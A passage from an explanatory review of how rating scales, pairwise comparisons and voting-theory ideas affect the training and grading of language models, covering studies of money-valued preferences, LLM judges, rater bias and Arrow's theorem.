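| Hospital | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Card company | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers record the same comparisons, in which model 1 wins on the dose and model 2 wins on the poem. A method that uses only these records has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. Repeating the comparisons a thousand times would not help if the results never changed.

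The theorem matters only if training has to accept worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. A model that could give the best answer to every prompt would suit both developers. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such trade-offs occur. They tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

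The result also depends on which comparisons raters make. A developer could show a rater both prompts and ask which of the two improvements matters more. This is still a choice between two options, but it distinguishes the hospital from the card company. For future work, Whitfill and Slocum suggest inferring values from choices between lotteries.

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and the Bradley-Terry model uses how often they choose an answer to estimate how much better it is. Even when each pair is judged only once, a reward model can pool similar pairs to make this estimate. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry models learn significant information about the size of differences from comparisons alone. This makes the theorem less important in practice but doesn't refute it, because win rates can still miss how much a difference matters.

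### Does asking for amounts of money help?

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments from five raters, who stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The raters reported that this took about 6–10% longer per item than a plain comparison. The researchers then trained some models with DPO, using only which answer won, and others with a version of DPO designed to match the stated amounts.

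In their most striking result, the model trained on amounts had a 56% lower error in predicting amounts that the models had not seen. This is good evidence that the amounts contain a learnable pattern that is missing from the winners alone, but weak evidence of a better chatbot, because only that model had trained on the format used in the test.

A small experiment came closer to the theorem. Raters judged the answers of two models that differed on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on winners, a statistically significant difference. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which makes a favourable outcome more likely.

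In a simulation, a reward model replaced human raters and supplied the exact difference in quality between answers. Training on those differences produced answers with a 50% higher average score than training only on which answer was better. The differences contained no human error, so the simulation shows what this kind of data could achieve if people reported it perfectly.

The results with real amounts were much closer:

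| Measure | Trained on winners | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount stated | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, when the answers differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, when they differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the model trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style. But guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much about which answers raters prefer. The scores also varied widely with the setting that limits how far training can change the model. At one value the first row became 50% and 65%, and at another both models scored 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these comparisons. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the gap in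 the last row is about ten wins. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, three benchmarks with objective answers, the models were within half a point of each other.

The data have limits too. Each training item came from a single rater, and on a separate set of shared items the raters agreed only about 67% of the time. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ much. If raters overstated every amount by the same factor, the relative sizes would still be correct, but overstating more for improvements that sound responsible, such as safety warnings, would distort them. The dataset also combines amounts of money with scores that raters gave relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

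They also divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This preserves the ratios between one rater's amounts, so if a rater would pay $20 for a safety fix and $1 for a nicer tone, the ratio is still 20 to 1 afterwards. But raters did not share training items, so if one rater happened to receive mostly trivial differences, the division would inflate them to match another rater's serious ones. Randomly assigning many items to each rater would limit this.

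No independent replication or direct reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. Related work suggests asking raters an easier question. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that people find it hard to report exact values but easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak. It also cites earlier results on elections in which even a little information about strength improved the outcome. Researchers could test the easier question by asking one group of raters a money question and another a strong-or-weak question about the same answers.

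### When has each format done better?

In Wang and colleagues' results, neither format scored higher in every category. Winner-only comparisons did better than ratings on maths and coding (97.9 against 95.8), where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong. Ratings did better on safety (94.6 against 90.5) and on a category that includes telling great answers from good ones (84.2 against 80.3). Weighting the comparisons by strength closed most of the gap in these last two categories but lowered the maths and coding score by about 2 points.

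Ratings have a clearer advantage when a developer wants to remove poor examples from training data, because a predicted rating describes a single answer. Wang and colleagues' rating-based models typically give scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison-based model, by contrast, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

Comparisons are the safer choice when raters see answers in isolation, have no shared standard, or judge answers that would mostly receive the top rating. The painting experts described earlier also agreed more when they compared. Reward models may likewise agree more with people when they compare. In robotics, *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that its best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with people's when it judged pairs and 0.42 when it scored items one at a time.

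Rating responses in money is most promising when prompts differ greatly in importance, as in a system that answers both medical questions and requests for poems. It helps less when all the prompts have similar stakes, because counting wins then gives nearly the same result as adding up values.

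## How does the scale affect the grades AI systems receive?

To grade a finished system, developers turn thousands of judgments into one number. This is usually an average rating, a win rate (with a tie counting as half a win) or a leaderboard score, which comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons among many systems. These grades can disagree even when they describe the same answers. Suppose a rater scores two systems' answers to five prompts from 1 to 5:

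| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| System B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 |

System B has the higher average. If the rater instead picked the answer they had scored higher for each prompt, A would win three prompts, tie one and lose one, for a win rate of 70%, counting the tie as half a win. A leaderboard would also put A first. A 70% win rate is a lead of 147 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

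The win rate ignores the size of the difference on prompt 5, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the medical error. B should get the better grade if the difference on that prompt matters more than the three small ones.

Leaderboard scores also rest on the assumption that one number per system can explain all the results. If system A beats system B 70% of the time and B beats system C 70% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. If A and C actually split their comparisons evenly, no set of scores fits all three results, and A's score depends partly on how often it was compared with B and with C.

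### When does an average reflect what people prefer?

Researchers have commonly averaged raters' scores of generated text and ranked systems by the result. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that this practice relies on assumptions about raters that often do not hold. They base their argument on utility theory, the branch of economics that represents preferences as numbers.

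For an average to reflect one person's preferences, equal steps on the scale have to represent equal gains. Economists define equal gains using gambles. If the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 are equal gains, a rater should be as happy with an answer worth a 4 as with a coin toss between a 3 and a 5. Using an AI system is a similar gamble, because the user doesn't know how good the next answer will be. A lawyer who needs dependable drafts might strongly prefer a system that always earns a 4 to one that alternates between 5 and 3, even though both average 4. Averaging across people also requires a point to mean the same thing to every rater.

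Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are most critical of Likert scales, which offer a fixed set of ordered options. They prove that these scales can reverse a true preference. Rounding is one way this can happen. Suppose a rater feels that system A's two answers are each worth 3.6, while system B's are worth 4.4 and 3.4. B is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. If the rater must round to whole numbers, A gets two 4s and B gets a 4 and a 3, so A wins by 4 to 3.5.

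Adding raters would not help if they all had exactly the same opinion of each answer. But if their opinions typically varied by half a point or more, some would round up and others down, and the averages would be close to 3.6 and 3.9. Rounding is therefore mainly a problem when there are few raters or they agree closely. Averaging more ratings is less effective at correcting a ceiling effect.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest improvements to the usual procedure but argue that even the improved version can't be used to evaluate open-ended tasks such as writing stories. For those, they propose system-level probabilistic assessment. Raters estimate the probability that they would prefer one system's output to another's, and a probability of 70% has a definite meaning, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5.

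When tested on stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, the method ranked the models in order of size. Average ratings recovered fewer than half of the expected preferences and showed no significant difference between Curie and Davinci, two of the models. The test assumes that larger models write better stories, which is plausible but not certain. The method also grades only whole systems, so its results can't be used to train a reward model to recognize which stories were good.

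### A test with known differences in quality

To check a grading method, researchers need to know which answers are better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each one at three levels, prompting it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

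The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared the three in pairs or scored them with a rubric. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, listing what an answer should contain, how many points to award for it, and how many to deduct for errors.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
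| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The advantage of comparisons looks much larger in the second row because the majority of many judgments can be right far more often than a single judgment. Lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The rubric scores were too close to chance to benefit as much from pooling. On some tasks the rubric may even have favoured the wrong level, in which case adding raters would have made the pooled result more likely to be wrong.

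On any one rubric criterion, answers from two different levels earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. A lawyer who thought one answer was better argued could not record this unless the rubric had a criterion for it. Differences in how harshly the lawyers graded can't easily explain the rubrics' poor results, because each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three levels. Yang and colleagues also found no general ceiling effect.

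#### How much of the result was length?

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer answers would have looked very accurate. To test whether length affected the lawyers' choices, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to repeat 300 comparisons. The researchers kept each excellent answer but replaced the other answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

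The researchers split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 43% to 94%). With lengths balanced, the excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons. This is slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures cover different sets of answers, and the follow-up did not include rubric scores.

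Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions. Rewriting the weaker answers may also have changed more than their length.

#### What the constructed levels can show

Yang and colleagues created the levels themselves, so their experiment tests how well each method detects the differences their prompt produced, not whether a client would care about them. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. They may have seen less value in the longer answers, but there were only seven lawyers in this group.

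The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas an ordinary answer might be precise but incomplete. Different rubrics might have done better. No lawyer gave an overall rating from 1 to 5, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about comparisons and ordinary rating scales.

### When a language model does the grading

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Researchers usually check LLM judges against human ratings, so the scale can affect both the judges' scores and the ratings they are checked against. In Li and colleagues' January 2026 study, six language models scored the same 150 items as the twelve graduate students. The table compares the students' average scores with the models'.

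| Scale | Agreement between students and models (1 is perfect) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0-to-5 scale gives the best agreement. Its lead over 0 to 100 is too small to mean much with 150 items. The drop on the 0-to-10 scale is larger, but a few of the students may have caused it. The reliability of the six men's average score was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The women's was between 0.92 and 0.94 on all three. The models' reliability was slightly higher on 0 to 10 than on the other scales.

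The best scale also depended on the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for judging how similar two sentences were, and on 0 to 10 for open-ended chatbot answers. A developer choosing a scale for an LLM judge would do better to test a few on their own task than to adopt 0 to 5 because of the overall result.

The models' scores were not always consistent across the three scales. Agreement between a model's scores on the different scales averaged 0.958 for questions about moral choices but only 0.740 for open-ended chatbot answers. Some of this inconsistency may be random, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs.

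#### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo and colleagues tested newer models on many more scales. Five models scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The 16 scales covered every combination of four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points), whole numbers or decimals, and numbering with or without negative values. The researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 by matching the ends of the scales:

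converted score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

When two scales differed in only one feature, a text's score changed by about 0.10 on average between them. About 20% of texts moved from one third of the range to another, for example from "moderately toxic" to "extremely toxic".

Rounding unavoidably causes part of the shift. A three-point scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after conversion, so if scores were spread evenly, switching from decimals to whole numbers would move them by 0.125 on average. The actual shift was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by about 0.013, but they moved by 0.078. Most of that shift must have other causes, which could include randomness between runs.

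The effect was largest for toxicity, where 29% to 40% of texts changed category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 12% to 22% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale started at 0 or 1, and 47% to 52% when it included negative numbers. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", even though the prompt put that label at the bottom of the scale. A model that does this on a −5 to +5 scale might give a mildly rude comment a 2, which converts to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, whereas a 2 on a 0-to-10 scale converts to 0.2.

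Detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues gave the models a rubric that described several aspects of each quality and had them score every aspect before giving a final score. The average shifts stayed within 0.007 of those without a rubric. This suggests that the models have difficulty turning a judgment into a number, and that describing toxicity does little to help with this. Having the models reason for longer reduced the shifts only slightly.

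These shifts may not change which system ranks first. If a new scale raises every system's score by 0.10, the order stays the same. Jo and colleagues scored individual texts rather than systems, so they did not compare system rankings. The shifts matter more when a developer uses a fixed cut-off, such as blocking every answer with a toxicity score above 0.67, or compares a new system's score with one from an older test that used another scale.

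#### Do models react to scales as people do?

Several of the effects that survey researchers found in people have counterparts in language models, though the direction and size may differ.

| Effect in people | Evidence from LLM judges |
|---|---|
| Negative numbers change the ratings | Found by Jo and colleagues, most strongly for toxicity |
| The number of points can change the ratings | Found by Jo and colleagues; 18% of texts changed category |
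| Sliders and fixed options give different ratings | Found by Jo and colleagues for decimals and whole numbers; 19% of texts changed category |
| Labelling every point reduces the effects of layout | Not tested in either study |
| Other items in the batch affect a rating | Not tested in either study, but Reiter and colleagues found that labels changed when models saw six tweets at a time |
| A scale with fewer points can shrink a gap between groups | Not tested in either study |

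Similar results may have different causes. Models may have learned from human writing that a negative number implies something bad, or they may handle some numbers less consistently than others. The direct comparison is also incomplete because Jo and colleagues did not ask people to score the same texts on all 16 scales.

#### Points, penalties and close calls

Scores from LLM judges can also go wrong when a scale combines rewards with penalties. When GPT-5.4 used the legal rubrics, answers at each higher quality level earned more points for good content (averaging 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also lost more for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The average totals were therefore 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent answers last. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. The larger deductions may arise because longer answers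 give a judge more text in which to find faults.

How good a judge looks also depends on which answers researchers test it on. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that LLM judges' scores followed average human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop would occur even if the judge were no less accurate, because when answers barely differ in quality, random error makes up more of the variation in their scores and lowers the correlation. The drop is still a problem for anyone comparing two strong systems, because many of their answers will be about equally good.

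### Separating the system's score from the grader's habits

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose estimating the quality of the systems and the habits of their graders in one statistical model. A grader can be a person or an LLM judge. In the simplest version, two graders rate two systems:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

Here φ plays the role of the felt score in the earlier model of a rating, and β₀ is its overall average. The grader is coded as +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the person, and the system as +1 for A and −1 for B. The difference between the two systems is therefore 2β₂, and the difference between the two graders is 2β₁. Cut points, which the model estimates from the data, turn φ into ratings:

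P(rating above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(c_j − φ))

Suppose β₀ is 0, β₁ is −0.5, β₂ is 0.4 and the cut point between a 3 and a 4 is 0. The chances of a rating of 4 or higher are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 71% | 52% |
| LLM judge | 48% | 29% |

Both graders favour A, but the LLM judge is harsher. If the person mostly graded B and the judge mostly graded A, B could get the better raw results. The model would estimate A's lead (0.8 on the scale of φ) separately from the judge's harshness (1.0), with a range of uncertainty for each. This works only if at least one grader rated answers from both systems. If the person had graded only B and the judge only A, the model could not separate the difference between the systems from the difference between the graders.

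This resembles the Rasch correction for severity, but Dubois and colleagues extend it to biases specific to LLM judges. They add a term for each combination of grader and system, which can show whether a judge gives extra credit to a system from its own model family. Other graders have to rate the same systems, since a high score from one judge could also mean the answers were good. With many graders, the statistical model can estimate the average difference between people and LLM judges and still identify unusually harsh individual graders.

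Researchers can also use the model to explain why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than they would by chance. Removing each grader's average harshness or leniency raised agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from some graders consistently scoring higher than others. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real LLM judges are.

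As with the Rasch model, a bias that every grader shares, such as a preference for longer answers, would still appear as a difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding answer length to the model so that it estimates how the systems would compare if their answers were equally long. For the legal answers in *JudgmentBench*, this would be fairer if the lawyers had favoured longer answers only for their length, but it would penalise the better answers if the extra text contained useful analysis.

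## Where does the comparison with voting fail?

Several common ways of pooling raters' answers are also voting rules. In *range voting*, every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. A developer who averages 1-to-5 ratings is using the same rule. In *approval voting*, voters approve as many candidates as they like and the most approvals wins, which is equivalent to counting thumbs-ups. The *Borda count* gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so the rank points in the three-rater example were Borda points. *Copeland's rule* counts how many rivals a candidate beats by a majority.

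Developers who fit the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons never count Borda points, but they can arrive at the same order. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two other raters rank them B, C, A. If all five compare every pair, the results are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals beaten by a majority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Bradley-Terry score (C set to 0) | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

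A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, which makes A the *Condorcet winner*. But B has the most Borda points and the highest score in the Bradley-Terry fit. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, although 60% of them prefer A.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two orders match. The best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate, because otherwise a small change to the answer's score would fit the data better. For example, B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 70%. The model predicts 58% and 82%, which also average 70%. An answer's average win rate is its Borda points divided by the maximum possible, which for B is 7 out of 10. Since a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate,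 the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda points.

The match is exact only if the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws both answers in each pair from the same pool, and uses a reward model that can give every answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this older result to RLHF in 2024. Halpern and colleagues add that a developer can change the voting rule without changing the formula. If several raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, the ranking follows Copeland's rule, and A comes first.

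The comparison with voting is sound for the step of training that pools raters' answers, but it fits the rest of the process less well. When raters disagree, any pooling method favours some of them over others, and voting theory describes how.

### There is no fixed list of candidates

Voters can see the full list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that raters see only a few samples from an endless supply of possible answers. The developer also needs a reward model that can score answers nobody has judged, whereas an election only has to choose a winner from the candidates who stand.

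Because there is no fixed list of answers, the developer's sampling decides which others an answer is compared with. Suppose C in the five-rater example is B with a spelling mistake. All five raters prefer B to C, which gives B five more wins and puts it first. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have come first by beating B three to two. With graded comparisons, raters could at least have recorded that B was only slightly better than C.

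Near-copies are common because language models tend to write many versions of the same few answers. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, propose giving an answer less weight the more similar answers it has. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, provided that raters' preferences change gradually from one answer to a similar one. The spelling mistake violates that condition, since a tiny change in the text turns indifference into a unanimous preference. Even if B and C shared the weight of a single answer, B would lead with a weighted win rate of 57.5% to A's 55% (counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie). The method also depends on how the developer measures similarity.

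Scoring unseen answers creates a problem that ordinary elections don't have. If every voter prefers one candidate to another, any standard voting rule ranks them in that order. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can violate this principle, called *unanimity*, if it computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. As an extreme example, a reward model that can score answers only by their length learns to give longer answers higher scores if they win most comparisons. It then scores the longer answer higher even in a pair where every rater chose the shorter one.

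A more flexible reward model could learn the exception, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in some richer models. Perfect unanimity is rare in practice, so the result matters mainly because it shows that a developer can choose a voting rule that respects unanimity and still train a model that does not.

### Who votes, and on what?

Voters in an election usually receive the same ballot, but each rater judges a small set of outputs that someone else chose, and some raters judge far more than others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects raters' influence. It shows that training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people's welfare as a simple lottery that picks one rater's judgment on each question and follows it.

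A rater who supplied 300 of the 1,000 judgments on medical questions would therefore have 30% of the say on those questions, and one who supplied three would have 0.3%. The result assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data. It still illustrates how far pooling judgments can be from giving each person an equal vote.

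Developers also choose the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested applicants for the InstructGPT project on how well they agreed with its researchers, and that agreement below 75% counted against them. If raters are hired to apply the company's own standard, this screening only checks that they can do the job, but if they are meant to express their own views, as voters do, it is like rigging an election by removing voters who disagree with the government.

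### When does every rater deserve equal weight?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. As an *extension* of the designers, they make the judgments the designers would have made with more time. As a source of *evidence*, they help the designers learn a fact or find out what a community thinks. As an *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the system affects.

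The table gives one of Coyne's examples for each role. The last column shows what the roles seem to imply about the weight of each rater's answer.

| Question | Role | Suitable raters | Equal weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who apply the designers' standard reliably | No, the designers may overrule anyone |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | No, more accurate raters should count for more |
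| Is it offensive to repeat a crude song lyric? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Yes, because the aim is to estimate how many people hold each view |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Authority | A random or representative sample | Usually, as a matter of fairness |

For questions of fact, a vote can estimate the right answer. As with the lawyers' pooled comparisons, a majority can be right far more often than one rater if each rater is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

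But giving every rater equal weight can waste what the better-informed raters know. Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time about whether two drugs are safe together, and five other raters are each right 60% of the time. The chance that the pharmacist is right and the other five are all wrong is 0.9 × 0.4⁵, or 0.0092. The chance that the pharmacist is wrong and the other five are all right is 0.1 × 0.6⁵, or 0.0078. So if all five disagree with the pharmacist, and both answers seemed equally likely at first, the pharmacist's answer is still slightly more likely to be correct.

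A rater's role also affects how a developer should treat differences in scoring. A rater who stands in for the designers but scores more harshly than they do is making an error, whatever the cause, and the designers can correct it with examples they have scored themselves. When a rater represents part of the public, the developer should correct only for how the rater habitually uses the scale, because a low opinion of chatbots is part of what the developer set out to measure.

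Coyne finds that real projects often mix roles for raters that don't go together. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences", which makes their raters an extension of the researchers. But they also told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Anthropic let its raters interpret these terms for themselves, which suits the evidence role, but discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel.

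The most serious mixture treats raters as both an authority and an extension of the designers, because raters can't decide independently if the designers remove those who disagree. A company that did this could claim public backing for choices it had made itself. Few projects clearly treat raters as an authority, and even Coyne's examples are debatable. In one of them, jury learning, the developer chooses which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions, so the developer keeps much of the power.

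### Do raters exaggerate on purpose?

In range voting, voters can gain influence by exaggerating. A voter whose honest scores for two candidates are 7 and 6 out of 10 can have ten times as much effect on the gap between them by reporting 10 and 0. A rater who spreads scores widely gains influence in the same way, but may spread them only out of habit.

The distinction matters because people who exaggerate deliberately can adapt to a correction. Standardising corrects for a general habit of using the whole scale, but rater 1 in the three-rater example could work around it by lowering B's score from 4 to 1, which would increase the standardised gap between A and B from 1.60 to 2.12.

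Dai and Fleisig consider strategic answers a less pressing problem for AI training than for elections. A rater can't easily foresee what one judgment will do, because there are a great many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. Still, there is some evidence that raters try to influence the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, in which raters often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from those answers. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow.

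A rater who doesn't mind blunt replies might still mark one down because they think other users deserve more courtesy. That score misreports the rater's own taste, but it may be closer to what the developer wants to know. This differs from a voter who exaggerates to outweigh other people, and the finding does not establish that raters stretch their scores for that reason.

Paid raters who will lose work if they disagree with the researchers have a reason to guess the expected answer, which would make the raters look more united than they are. Voting theory is less useful here because it usually assumes that voters care about who wins, not about what officials think of their ballots.

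When a comparison records only the winner, raters can't gain by exaggerating because they have no way to express a stronger preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody benefits from misreporting if each question is put to a separate vote and extra support for an answer never hurts it. Ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches this kind of voting rule when raters always choose the answer they like better, again assuming that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the mix of questions stays the same.

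The drawback is that strong preferences count no more than weak ones. Suppose nine people slightly prefer one answer and a tenth person would suffer badly from it. Following a randomly chosen person's wishes would select the harmful answer 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case, although the losses were limited in the four real datasets they examined. A scale that lets people report how much they care therefore gives the developer useful information, but it also lets raters exaggerate.

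### Training uses the whole score

In an election for one post, a candidate who wins by a single vote takes office just like one who wins by a million. In training, the size of the gap between scores affects how the model behaves. If training reaches its ideal result, Halpern and colleagues give the probability of each answer as:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is larger when the developer sets a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three answers in the five-rater example a third of the time.

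| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | less than 0.1% |

With k at 10, B's share passes 95%, so a gap of only 0.31 in the scores nearly eliminates the answer that most raters preferred. Doubling every score would not change who wins an election, but here it has the same effect as doubling k. Two reward models can therefore rank every answer identically and still produce very different chatbots. Most of the standard conditions for a good voting rule concern only the order or the winner, so a developer can't use them to decide how large the gaps should be.

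Unlike an election for a single post, a language model can also give different answers at different times. This helps when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because any single answer would lose to another. A *maximal lottery* gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other mixture would beat it on average. If the three majorities are equally large, each answer gets a probability of one third. *Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models, by training a model so that no other model's answers would beat its own more than half the time.

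A lottery does not always protect minorities. In the five-rater example, A beats both of its rivals, so there is no circle and the maximal lottery would choose A every time. The two raters who ranked A last would never get either of the options they prefer.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply to ratings?

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

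- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- It orders any two options using only how people order those two. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- It does not simply copy one person's ranking.

The Bradley-Terry fit in the five-rater example violates the third condition, because whether A or B comes first depends on the misspelled answer C. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares training formulas with voting rules, and every rule in its table fails this condition, including Copeland's. The rules differ in which other conditions they meet. For example, Copeland's rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, while the Borda count may not.

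Range voting averages each option's scores separately, so a third option, C, can change the order of A and B only by changing the scores raters give them. Range-frequency theory predicts that seeing C will often change those scores, since people stretch the scale over whatever options are in front of them.

A second problem remains even if the scores never change. Averaging treats a point from one rater as equal to a point from another, but each rater's scores may be meaningful only relative to that rater's other scores. In that case, doubling all the distances between one person's scores would describe the same opinions, and a sensible rule should return the same result. With averaging, however, stretching the scores of raters 2 and 3 far enough would make B win the three-rater example. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility returns if a rule has to ignore such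 changes, even though scores contain more information than rankings.

Standardising each rater's scores prevents this kind of stretching from changing the result, but it violates independence. In the three-rater example, B wins on standardised scores. If raters 2 and 3 had given C a 1 instead of a 5, their scores would have been more spread out, and standardising would have shrunk their one-point preferences for B. A would then have won by 0.78 to 0.50, although nobody had changed a score for A or B.

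Ratings therefore avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem only to the extent that developers can compare scores between people. Anchor items, vignettes and questions with a natural zero can help them measure this. The comparison doesn't have to be perfect. A developer who knew only that no rater's spread was more than twice another's could still conclude that A should win, because the result would reverse only if the spreads differed by a factor of three.

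Dai and Fleisig also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input can't work. Which of the theorem's conditions matter depends on the decision. The independence condition deserves more attention in AI training than in many elections, because the developer can change the set of alternatives by generating another batch of answers.

### How much can be lost by recording only an order?

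Arrow's theorem shows that a perfect rule is impossible without showing how bad the available rules are. A measure called *distortion* addresses this. It assumes that each person gets some amount of welfare from each option, and that the rule receives only their votes:

distortion = welfare from the best option / welfare from the chosen option

Researchers calculate distortion for the worst case among all the preferences that could have produced the votes, so a voting rule with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible welfare.

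If people always vote for what they prefer, the winning answer can be much worse on average than the losing one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40% prefer B by 0.8. A wins the vote, although B is better on average by 0.26. But real raters are inconsistent, especially when two answers seem nearly equal to them. Researchers can account for this in the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the difference in value by a number, β, which is higher for more consistent raters. With β at 5, raters in the first group choose A only 62% of the time, while those in the second group choose B 98% of the time. B then wins 62% of all comparisons, because inconsistency makes the win rate depend partly on how strongly raters prefer each answer.

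Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, use this model to calculate how much welfare each rule guarantees. For both the Borda count and Copeland's rule, they prove:

distortion ≤ β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

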